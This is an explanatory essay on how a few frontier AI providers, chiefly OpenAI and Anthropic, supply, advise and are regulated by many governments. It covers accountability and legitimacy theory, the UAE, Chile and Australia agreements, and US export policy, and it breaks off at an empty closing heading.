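# One AI company serving many governments: influence, accountability and oversight

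## What changes when many governments rely on one AI company

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and governments in many countries now use those models to draft documents, answer the public, write software and analyse data. Some of the same companies also advise governments on how to regulate AI. States have long bought vehicles, medicines and software from foreign firms. Unlike a lorry, which a government keeps after delivery, an AI model of this kind usually stays with the company, which sells access by the request and can change the model for every customer at the same time.

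A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough specialised chips can run the model. The provider is the company that trains the model and controls access to it. A client government is one that uses the model or takes the provider's advice. The provider's home state is the state whose law binds it directly, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States.

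### How a government reaches a model, and how the model changes

The simplest way for a government to use a company's model is through a chat product, where a civil servant types a question into a website or app and the provider runs everything behind it. A programming interface lets the government's own software send text to the provider's computers and receive an answer. A tax agency, for example, can build the model into its case files without taxpayers seeing the provider's name. A government can also buy access through a cloud company, which runs the model in its own data centres and sells it alongside storage and security. Or it can run a model on hardware it controls, if it has the model's weights. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those of their strongest models, so this route usually means a weaker model or a specially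 negotiated installation. It is also expensive, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*, a paper on how far a country can control its own AI.

The routes differ most when the provider updates something. A hosted service has several parts: the weights, standing instructions that the provider puts ahead of the user's text, filters that block some requests or replies, and software that decides which version of the model handles each request. The provider can change any of these. To replace the weights, it trains the model further, tests the result, loads it onto its servers and redirects traffic. Every customer on that service then gets the new version. A provider may let customers stay on a dated version for a time. This keeps the weights fixed until the provider retires them, but the filters and instructions can still change. Because the customer has no copy of the model,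 it can detect a change only by asking the same questions before and after and comparing the answers.

Singh and Sengupta warn that repeated updates of this kind can gradually shift a model's behaviour until it no longer matches what the buyer intended, and they want governments to build up staff who can audit models over the long term. They base this warning on how the technology works, and did not measure drift in any government's system. A government that runs its own copy avoids the problem because the model changes only when its engineers install an update. However, fixes for dangerous flaws also have to wait for those engineers.

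### Four roles

An AI company can have four relationships with the same government. It is a supplier when a pensions office pays for a chatbot that summarises letters. It is an adviser when the ministry drafting an AI law asks the company's staff which safety tests the law should require. It provides infrastructure when it builds a data centre that will run the government's services. And it is regulated when the country's data protection authority investigates whether the chatbot leaked the letters.

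Each of these roles is ordinary on its own, but combining them causes difficulty. The company that advises on safety tests will have to pass them, and an authority that wants to suspend the chatbot must consider that the pensions office can no longer get through its post without it. Broad agreements, such as those OpenAI has signed with national governments, can combine several of these roles in one relationship. Governments also receive advice less visibly, through the chatbot itself. When an official asks it how other countries regulate AI, the answer depends partly on the company's training choices, whether or not anyone at the company meant to give advice.

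### Accountable to whom

Whether a provider is accountable for its conduct in these roles depends on what accountability means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens observed that the word had come to cover every good quality a public body might have, and he defined it more narrowly. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

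The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not have hired the actor. Consequences range from fines to a veto to a ruined reputation, and Bovens requires only that they be possible. Publishing information alone does not count as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consultation does not count either, because it takes place before a decision, while accountability concerns decisions already made.

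By this test, a provider is clearly accountable to its home state, whose regulators, courts and legislature can demand documents, question executives and impose penalties. The state can also use export controls to forbid the supply of a technology to foreigners or require a license for it. A client government abroad usually has only a contract. It can ask about outages and data handling, withhold payment and leave, which are real consequences for conduct the contract covers. But the contract often doesn't cover decisions about who else gets the model, what the next update changes or how the company responds to an order from its home state.

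A client government could pass its own law, but it would have to enforce it against a company whose executives, servers and money are mostly elsewhere. Its last resort would be to bar the product, which may hurt a small country more than the company. A large market has a better chance of enforcing its rules. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) notes that the European Union has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. A company accountable to only one state is therefore an extreme case, but small states are much closer to that situation than the EU is.

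In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject the usual complaint that international bodies lack accountability. They write that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, and that more accountability of this kind could entrench the Bank's defects. Similarly, tighter supervision by an AI company's home state would make the company more accountable without giving any other government a say, and could leave other governments worse off where their interests differ from the home state's.

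### Legitimacy

Legitimacy concerns whether someone has the right to exercise power over people. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. Decisions have input legitimacy when they originate in the preferences of the people they bind, and output legitimacy when they serve those people's common interest and solve problems that people could not solve alone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the decision-making process, including its openness and transparency.

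Scharpf worried that a government's decisions can affect people in other countries who have no vote on them. His example was the German central bank, whose interest rates might be legitimate in Germany and still cause unemployment in France, where nobody had approved them. An American restriction on an AI model raises the same problem, because voters in the United States chose the government that imposes it, but the users it affects abroad did not. When the provider changes a model on its own initiative, no electorate chose the decision-maker. The arrangement may look much better when judged by its results, since the service may be excellent.

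Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons to discount the kind of consent client governments give when they sign a contract. A government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak democracy hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would hurt it so much. They still presume that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but they add three substantive tests. The institution must not persist in serious injustices, it must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and its conduct must roughly match its stated procedures and goals. The more of these tests it meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Persistently withholding the information outsiders need to check whether it meets them is enough to count against it.

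They were writing about trade and finance bodies, not companies, and a provider mostly sells a service. But a provider also writes rules of use and can suspend a client that breaks them, which is close to their definition of ruling as making rules and penalizing non-compliance. The comparison is weaker on voluntariness. Most states could still run their ministries without a frontier model, so they consent more freely than a poor country consents to world trade rules, though this will be less true as public services come to depend on the models.

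### One agent, several masters

Even a provider that wanted to satisfy every government it serves would face conflicting demands. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyzes this kind of problem, in which one agent's action affects several principals who want different things and each try to influence it. The paper distinguishes delegated common agency, in which the principals choose to entrust decisions to the same agent, from intrinsic common agency, in which several authorities have power over an agent whether or not it consents, as when state and federal governments tax the same firm. Client governments resemble the principals in delegated common agency. The home state's power is intrinsic, because a provider can drop a foreign client but must still obey the law of the country where it is based. The United States government is also a customer, so it has both kinds of influence.

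Suppose a provider can run its strongest model for one more large customer this month. A foreign government offers $10 million for the capacity and the home state offers $6 million, so the foreign government would win on price alone. The home state then threatens to cancel other contracts if the capacity goes abroad, which would cost the provider $7 million. Selling abroad would now bring in only $3 million after that loss, compared with $6 million from selling at home. The foreign government would have to bid more than $13 million to win. The home state gets the capacity without carrying out its threat, and could lower its own bid to anything above $3 million. If the original bids reflected what the capacity was worth to each side, it now goes to the government that gains less from it.

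The general theory predicts better outcomes than this, but under assumptions that fit the case badly. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals simultaneously announce what they will pay for each possible outcome, without coordinating. They cannot see the agent's action, and the agent responds to the sum of their offers. The combined payments bring about the resulting action at the lowest possible cost. That action is fully efficient whenever the principals, acting together, could have achieved the ideal result at the ideal cost. When they could not, their failure to coordinate generally makes the outcome even worse. The model leaves almost completely open how the principals divide the gains. It also assumes that any principal can stop the agent from taking part. A home state with export controls comes close to having that power, but a client government can only cancel its own contract,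 and the provider carries on serving everyone else.

A similar case may have occurred in April 2026, involving companies rather than a foreign government. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House objected, mainly on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. One unnamed person said some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) cites an administration official who confirmed the opposition, but it attributes the point about computing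 power to the Journal. Anthropic denied that computing power was a problem, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The White House's objection is therefore well attested, but only one anonymous account links it to computing power.

### What could go wrong

Seven risks follow from these arrangements.

- Cut-off: the provider or its home state withdraws a service on which public offices depend. In June 2026 the White House was already pressing for limits on the newest models, to the criticism that Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported.
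- Unequal access: some governments get the strongest model, or get it months earlier, and the rest make do.
- Shared error: governments that consult the same model make the same mistake at the same time, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.
- Built-in slant: the training data and the company's choices tilt answers towards one country's language, law or politics.
- Conflict of roles: the company advises on rules that will bind it, or becomes too useful to discipline.
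- Leakage between clients: what one government types in reaches another, through a security failure, through the company's staff or through later training on the data.
- Harm without remedy: a model injures somebody, and no court or authority within that person's reach can compel an explanation or compensation.

Protecting against one of these risks may not protect against another. A government that runs the model's weights on its own machines is much safer from being cut off and from leaks, but it still gets the model's slant, because the slant is in the weights.

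### The case for relying on a few providers

Training a frontier model is beyond the budget of most states. For a small country the realistic alternative to a foreign provider is a weaker model or none, and by Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit that counts heavily in the provider's favour. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, make the economic argument with a planning model. They let O, between 0 and 1, stand for a country's openness to foreign AI. The benefits of openness are g ln(1 + kO), which rise ever more slowly, and the exposure to risk is pO, which rises steadily. With a weight α on sovereignty and a sensitivity λ to exposure, the best level of openness is

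O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

as long as that falls between 0 and 1. A country that cares more about sovereignty or fears exposure more should open up less, but for a wide range of values neither isolation nor complete openness is best. The weak spot is p. In the model it is a constant, the same whether a country's foreign suppliers number one or ten, and a sudden cut-off of every ministry at once looks nothing like a steady cost. The authors do allow that the exposure cost could rise more steeply.

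A second argument is about safety. The provider often sees a model's dangers before any customer can, and a safeguard that it installs once protects every government on the service, including those with no experts of their own. Wang, in a preprint from the Toronto company Ond Holdings, sets out this case fairly before arguing for limits on it. He would give the provider strong authority over the release of dangerous capabilities, but give the final word on a particular action to the organisation that bears its consequences. He calls the danger on the provider's side "authority without consequence". Wang writes about organisations within a country and also promotes a particular control system for them, but his division of labour would suit a client government reasonably well. The company would decide whether a model is safe to offer, while a pensions office, for example, would decide whether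 to stop someone's pension.

Competition among AI providers protects governments best against risks from the providers themselves. A government that has kept its software portable can switch providers, so it has less to fear from a price rise, an unwelcome update or one company's outage. Switching helps much less against interference by the state where the rival providers are all based. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. To hedge against such restrictions, a client government would need a supplier under another state's law, such as the French company Mistral, or model weights it already holds.

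## OpenAI's agreements with national governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for foreign governments, on 7 May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The programme grew out of Stargate, a project in which OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank are building very large data centres in the United States. OpenAI offered to help partner countries build data centres within their borders, to supply a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and to set up start-up funds using both local money and its own. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, an expansion that the launch announcement linked to continued American leadership in AI. OpenAI's first goal was ten projects.

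OpenAI also promised to coordinate with the US government. In a companion paper on security, it commits to extending its technological lead, building an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It was already talking to the officials who oversee export controls. The paper also says that nobody gets access to OpenAI's models without its direct approval, and that the company assesses the risks of each new deployment because some models may be too dangerous for certain places. A country could therefore have the necessary chips and still need OpenAI's permission to run the next model on them.

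Few countries can afford a Stargate, and the programme soon added cheaper offerings. *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that OpenAI put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of the programme in December 2025. A month later, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) announced new work on education, health, skills certificates, disaster response, cybersecurity and support for start-ups. It argued that most people use only a small part of what the models can do. By OpenAI's own measurements, the typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as the typical user, and some countries use three times as much per person as others. These figures don't establish that heavier use leaves a country better off.

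The most recent dated total is eleven participating countries, from a Reuters report carried by RTÉ in January 2026. The number has probably risen since. In May Malta agreed to a deal that gives its citizens the paid version of ChatGPT for free, and in November Chile became the latest country to join (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Osborne is also courting Canada, which he called an "obvious place" for a data centre (BetaKit, *OpenAI managing director says Canada an “obvious place” for data centre*).

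### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi agreements

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, from May 2025, announced a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and in September of that year Middle East AI News still described them as planned for the coming months. According to EnterpriseAM, G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the cluster, but OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate in the United States, but the announcement doesn't give the amount. The announcement also promised ChatGPT "nationwide". The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access* reported that OpenAI later clarified this meant access across the country, not free personal subscriptions.

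On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, added four agreements with OpenAI after its crown prince met Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) and The Free Press Journal describe them. The first covers converting government rules into a form that AI can apply. Under the second, the state oil company ADNOC uses OpenAI's models for its hardest technical problems, and under the third, the state investor Mubadala uses them to analyse investments. The fourth runs for five years and spreads OpenAI's products through government, business and education. Inception42, a company owned by G42, is a party to the last three and helped build the pilot for the first, so much of what OpenAI sells to the emirate passes through one local firm.

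### How the "machine-readable government" pilot works

The first agreement is already being put into practice at Abu Dhabi's food safety authority, which checks food imports. The Department of Government Enablement, which modernises Abu Dhabi's administration, leads the project. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative* gives the fullest account of how the project works.

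1. The government chooses a set of written rules, and a tool called the Policy Adoption Engine turns them into automated checks. The food authority's rules run to thousands of documents.
2. When an importer applies, the system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT models, compares the application with the relevant rules.
3. The system produces an outcome and links it to the clause behind it, so that an official can look the clause up.
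4. Officials set the standards, review complex applications and remain responsible for the final decision.

Faisal Al Hawi, who directs the department's AI work, said in The National's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) that some complex cases that used to take a few days to a week now take minutes. He gave no error rate, so it is impossible to tell whether the faster decisions are as good as the slower ones.

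Al Hawi says that humans keep judgement and decisions in the fourth step, but the announcement also says that the system can process routine cases "autonomously" around the clock. If nobody looks at a routine application before the permit goes out, the official's responsibility is only formal. The framework isn't meant to make autonomous decisions that materially affect people's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. That limit is sensible, but Abu Dhabi plans to extend the system to building permits and business licences, and deciding on a licence involves deciding whether the applicant is eligible.

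The first step can also change policy unintentionally. Suppose a rule says that fish must arrive "properly chilled", and the engine turns this into a limit of 4°C. An inspector who used to accept 5°C has lost that discretion, though nobody amended the rule. The audit trail would not reveal the problem, because the check would still link to the correct clause. Someone, ideally not involved in building the automated checks, would have to compare them with past decisions. Gulf News mentions no such outside review and no special appeal route for importers the system rejects.

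Abu Dhabi obtained strong terms on data. The models run on chips inside the UAE, the government owns the data the system generates, and nobody may use that data to train models. US law may still reach data processed in the UAE, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

### Britain, the education partners and Chile

Other agreements involve much less hardware. In July 2025 Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding to explore uses of AI in justice, defence, security and education. British civil servants had already tried Humphrey, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and helped them navigate official guidance and draft documents. According to Invezz's *From UK to US* (2025), the trial saved hundreds of hours and helped lead to the memorandum. Such a memorandum usually doesn't oblige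 the government to buy anything, but it lets the company discuss a ministry's needs before the ministry invites bids.

The agreements with Greece and Estonia mainly concern schools. Both countries belong to Education for Countries, a branch of the programme whose first partners also included Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and Italy's association of university rectors. Singapore joined in May (OpenAI, 2026). The partners get wider access to OpenAI's tools, training for teachers and students, and large-scale research into how AI affects learning. According to Osborne, OpenAI works with the governments to improve its own models and teaching products. The research into learning could be very useful, because few schools can run a large trial alone. But OpenAI has an interest in the results because it sells the product, so a ministry would do well to let independent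 researchers choose the measures and publish whatever they find.

Chile's agreement, signed on 17 November 2026, involves the least commitment. The country's science ministry and OpenAI will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and helping start-ups. OpenAI says the memorandum includes no commitment to invest or buy, and leaves specific activities, resources and access to technology to later agreements. Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) reports that a joint committee will meet monthly at first, choose the first agencies and uses, and judge success by time saved, service quality and user satisfaction. The first phase costs the state nothing, but agencies that want specific projects afterwards will have to pay. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) notes that the announcement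 gives no prices.

ABC Color's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reports that Gael Yeomans, a deputy who leads the opposition party Frente Amplio, objected at once. She formally asked the minister for the text of the agreement, which the government had not released. She also criticised the joint committee because a supplier would help to identify the state's needs before any tender. The article also reports the government's assurances, made when it announced the agreement, that it involves no purchase or exclusivity and that the training will not use citizens' personal information or confidential state databases. Those assurances cover data in the training phase, but they don't answer her objection about tenders. The committee could describe the work in a way that suits OpenAI, even if the tender is formally open to other companies. Chile could reduce that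 risk by publishing the committee's minutes and letting rival companies comment on each proposed use before a tender.

The table compares the agreements on the basis of the announcements and press reports. "Not stated" means that these leave the point open.

| Agreement | Is the text public? | Is it binding? | What does the government get or buy? | Who can end it? | Who checks results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
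| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | Announcement only | Not stated | A 1 GW cluster and nationwide ChatGPT; the UAE also invests in US Stargate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Abu Dhabi, November 2026 | Announcements only | Signed agreements, one for five years; terms not stated | OpenAI models on chips in the UAE, with engineering and consulting | Not stated | The Department of Government Enablement, for the pilot |
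| Britain, July 2025 | Yes | Memorandum, so usually not | Joint exploration of uses | Either side, if it is not binding | Not stated |
| Greece and Estonia, education | Summaries only | Not stated | Access to tools, training and research | Not stated | Ministries, universities and researchers, together with OpenAI |
| Chile, November 2026 | Not when signed | No | Free training and advice; agencies pay for later projects | Either side, since it binds neither | A joint committee of the ministry and OpenAI |

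In Chile and in the education programme, OpenAI helps to assess its own work. A joint committee can ask good questions, but it is not a forum in Bovens's sense, because OpenAI, which should answer for its conduct, is also one of the questioners. Parliaments and audit offices could serve as forums, but they would first need the texts of the agreements.

### The American export programme

OpenAI says that the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program supports its agreement with Chile, and describes itself as an "anchor partner" of the programme. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. President Trump ordered the programme, then called the American AI Exports Program, in July 2025 to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI.

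Groups of companies apply with a package that covers chips, data systems, models, security and applications. An American company must lead each group. A package normally meets the American-content test if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware is American, and Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. The rules exclude Chinese companies and almost all Chinese technology, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It announced the first 33 approved groups on 16 November, the day before Chile signed. American diplomats will now offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". Approved groups also get faster export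 reviews and priority for federal financing, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

To have its package included in the American AI Exports Program, a group must satisfy the Commerce Secretary that the package serves the US national interest. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, each proposal must name a target country, identify the foreign competition there and explain how the sale would advance American interests. The criteria do not include the buyer's interests, though a package that no country wanted would do little for American exports.

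Chile has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, and the memorandum leaves it free to deal with anyone else, so it would go too far to conclude that Chile is carrying out American policy. OpenAI does not explain what support the programme provides, and an agreement to explore training is much less than a package of chips and software. Some American critics doubt that the programme changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) warns that it could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants more exports, points out that OpenAI and others were already winning foreign partnerships through ordinary business. If they are right, the Chile agreement mainly helps OpenAI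 find customers, with the US government's approval.

The three sets of interests coincide as long as Chile wants what OpenAI sells. They would diverge if Chile preferred a Chinese model or wanted to buy from both the United States and China, as IFP, another Washington think tank, expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to do. The Commerce Department can also refuse access to American technology. On 15 November, the day before it announced the approved groups, it issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop restricted users from reaching the chips through data centres in third countries. OpenAI has said that Stargate UAE could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.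 Rules of this kind would give Washington a say in which of those users could rent Stargate UAE's computing power.

### "Democratic AI" and the UAE

OpenAI says these partnerships are meant to spread "democratic AI". Its launch text gives three examples of what this means: people are free to choose how they work with and direct AI, governments do not use AI to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, which is a federation of hereditary monarchies and has no political parties.

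The objection is strongest for the second example. A government whose people cannot vote it out has fewer outside checks on how it uses AI, so any limit would have to come from the contract or the supplier. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE says the partnership is rooted in democratic values, but it sets no limit on surveillance or policing. The food-import pilot's restriction on high-stakes decisions is useful, but it is part of a framework that Abu Dhabi's government runs and could change. OpenAI has separate National Security Principles, which come up again in connection with the Pentagon.

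OpenAI defends working with the UAE by comparing it with the alternative. At the launch, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued that the world would soon have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was "a window" in which to get a large part of it to build on the democratic kind (Maginative, *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*). On this view, refusing would not have made the UAE any freer, but would have sent the country to a Chinese supplier and lost OpenAI whatever influence it has as joint operator of the cluster.

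This is a reasonable argument for selling American AI to the UAE, but it changes the meaning of "democratic". If the UAE's system is democratic because an American company built it, the word describes the supplier's country rather than how the buyer governs. The security paper's phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI" fits that reading. The influence Lehane's argument depends on would also belong to OpenAI and the US government. People living in the UAE would gain control over AI only if one of the two used its position on their behalf, and the announcements contain no commitment to do so. ITIF advised the Commerce Department to drop talk of values and sell American AI on its economic and security benefits, which buyers could at least check.

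### Free access and dependence

Several of these agreements begin with something free, such as training in Chile or subscriptions in Malta. The US government has gone furthest with such offers, and its prices are public. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, for $1 per agency for a year (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced new terms that September, which run from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. The licence, normally $15 per user per month, is free, and agencies pay half price for what they use. The terms also cover state, local and tribal governments, which together with the federal government employ about 23 million people.

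An agency with 10,000 users and monthly consumption worth $100,000 at full price would pay $50,000 a month under the offer. If today's standard prices applied from January 2029, it would pay $100,000 a month for the same consumption and $150,000 for licences, five times as much in total. The agency could avoid this increase by negotiating a new discount or leaving, and its bargaining power would depend on how easily it could leave.

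GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, requires no minimum order or commitment to spend, and has invited other AI companies to make similar offers. Its acting head of acquisition said that the first cheap deals let agencies try the technology before a long procurement, and called payment by use "the next logical step". That is a good reason for a trial, but a supplier would also hope for this outcome, with agencies relying on the product in their daily work and paying for what they use. OpenAI says that Georgia's revenue department now digitises a tax form in 15 minutes, down from as long as two weeks. A department that has reorganised its staff around that speed will find it hard to go back, even though no contract requires it to keep using the product.

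Dependence comes from what an agency would have to redo if it switched companies, including training staff, connecting the model to its own software and testing whether the answers are reliable. The discount alone doesn't prove dependence, because if agencies could move the same work to a rival within weeks, it would simply save taxpayers money. The best evidence will be what agencies do when the discount ends. Until then, an agency could run a sample of its work on a second company's model each year and record what switching would cost.

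Chile has less bargaining power than the US government, and its agencies will enter the paid phase without a published price. Abu Dhabi is better protected. Its government owns the intellectual property in the applications it builds on OpenAI's models and has also given 35,000 staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced in July. Microsoft is also American, so having Copilot offers little protection against an order from the US government. But if OpenAI raised its prices, Abu Dhabi could use its machine-readable rules with another company's model after retesting the checks.

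## Anthropic's memoranda with Australia and Rwanda: supplier, adviser and regulated company at once

In Chile, OpenAI helps the government decide what it might need to buy. Anthropic has more roles in Australia. Under a memorandum of 1 April 2026, it discusses the risks of its own models with safety officials and explores work for the public service. While negotiating the memorandum, Anthropic also gave its views on rules that would apply to it. On 17 February, it had signed a memorandum with Rwanda, whose government had much less to bargain with than Australia's.

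### The Australian memorandum, clause by clause

The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its short memorandum with Anthropic. In several places, Anthropic (2026) promised more in its announcement than the memorandum contains.

Clause 2.1 provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies that include Australia's AI Safety Institute, a new government team that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Anthropic's announcement, the company will share findings on what new models can do and how they could cause harm, and will take part in joint safety evaluations. Neither document gives the institute a right to test models before release or sets a deadline for reporting a danger.

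Clause 3.1 covers the use of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's research on how people use Claude, to study AI's economic effects on mining and other natural resources, farming, healthcare and finance. Anthropic says it will share the index's data with the government. Such data is hard to get elsewhere, but it covers only Claude, so it leaves out a farm that uses ChatGPT or a clerk who lost her job to another company's model.

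Anthropic agrees to align its Australian operations with the government's "Expectations" for the data centre industry. These guidelines require companies to show how they will find renewable energy and limit emissions, according to The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says 'exploring' Australia data centre investments*. The memorandum doesn't commit Anthropic to invest anything. In September, Queensland premier David Crisafulli said the company would move into a digital park due to open in 2027, as Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026) reported.

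Clause 5.3 comes closest to a sale. Under it, Anthropic and the public service will explore training for officials, practical uses of AI, and "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The text includes no test of whether the models reflect those values. Separately, Anthropic gave four research institutions A$3 million in credits to use its models.

The memorandum has no legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, leaves the government free to make similar arrangements with other companies, and commits neither side to a further agreement. It has no clause on confidentiality, duration or termination. Either side can therefore leave at any time, but the memorandum also sets no date for checking whether the arrangement has worked.

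### What the public can see of the negotiation

Australia's freedom-of-information law lets anyone request government documents, and officials must cite a legal ground for whatever they withhold. Several requests have led to the release of documents about Anthropic. The most useful is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing for ministers on the signing, named after Anthropic's chief executive. Officials wrote that the government wanted to encourage Anthropic to invest, and described the memorandum as a "head agreement" under which departments could later negotiate detailed arrangements, for instance on AI safety or the public service's use of AI.

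The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) has also released emails between Anthropic and ministers' offices. On 6 February an adviser told the company that the government had accepted its changes to the draft "with only two minor exceptions". She also asked for its thoughts on clause 5.3, which the government was adding, so the idea of including public-service work in the memorandum seems to have come from the government, the buyer. On 3 February officials had given other departments, which had commented on earlier versions, two days to object to the final drafts, according to emails from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026).

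The released papers don't include Anthropic's changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the company corrected the wording or removed commitments. The government also withheld the "Engagement Architecture" plan for the relationship and the Department of Home Affairs' security advice. It blanked out everything under "Sensitivities" in the ministers' briefing, saying that release could damage international relations. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US government over military use of Claude, but the visible text doesn't confirm that the section concerned this dispute.

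The published memorandum may not be the whole agreement. On 13 March the department sent Anthropic an updated draft and a "Confidentiality Deed" for discussion. A deed is a formal document that courts can enforce. The papers do not show what it contained or whether anyone signed it. If both sides did, they have a binding agreement with secret terms in addition to the non-binding memorandum.

Even so, Australians know far more about this agreement than Chileans knew about theirs when their government signed it. Australians could read the text immediately, and journalists and members of parliament can use the emails to question ministers. Anthropic has no comparable duty to release its papers.

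### Advice from a company with a stake

While the two sides negotiated, Anthropic was also talking to the government about at least three policies that affect its business.

The department consulted Anthropic while developing the data-centre Expectations. On 12 March, 11 days before the government released the final version, officials promised the company a copy of the draft. Anthropic then agreed in the memorandum to follow these guidelines.

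The second policy was the AI Safety Institute. The government planned to announce it on 25 November 2025, according to a ministerial submission from the department, and was still setting it up during the talks. In February the adviser promised Anthropic meetings on the institute's role and its "engagement model", meaning how it would deal with companies such as Anthropic. She also mentioned meetings on barriers to investment, on which the company was preparing a paper.

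The third was copyright. Australian artists accuse Anthropic and other AI companies of pushing for looser laws so that they can train models on local songs and books. In March a minister's adviser suggested using part of a meeting about the memorandum to discuss model training, and Anthropic agreed. About two weeks later a senior official welcomed a separate meeting on copyright and offered to invite the Attorney-General's Department, as emails released by the department show. The government already had a Copyright and AI Reference Group to advise it on these questions, but Anthropic was not a member, so it made its case in meetings without the artists present.

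None of this is improper. Officials would probably write worse data-centre guidelines if they didn't consult the companies that build data centres, and everyone in the room knew that Anthropic was speaking for itself. The risk is that Anthropic's views get more weight because the same officials also want its investment and technology. The memorandum rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, but it doesn't cover who officials hear from before they decide, or how often.

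Safety evidence creates a harder conflict. Suppose Anthropic finds in its tests that a new version of Claude gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations with nurses, just as a health department is considering a contract. Reporting the result promptly would help the institute but could lose Anthropic the contract. An honest company would report it anyway, but if a less honest one kept quiet, the institute might never find out. Joint evaluations would reduce this risk if the institute chose the tests and could publish the results, but neither the memorandum nor the announcement includes a commitment to either.

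Singapore's position is more complicated. On 14 October it signed its own memorandum with Anthropic covering safety evaluation. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February. The fund and the ministry that signed the memorandum are separate bodies, but the state now has a financial interest in a company whose models it will help to evaluate.

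### The case for signing

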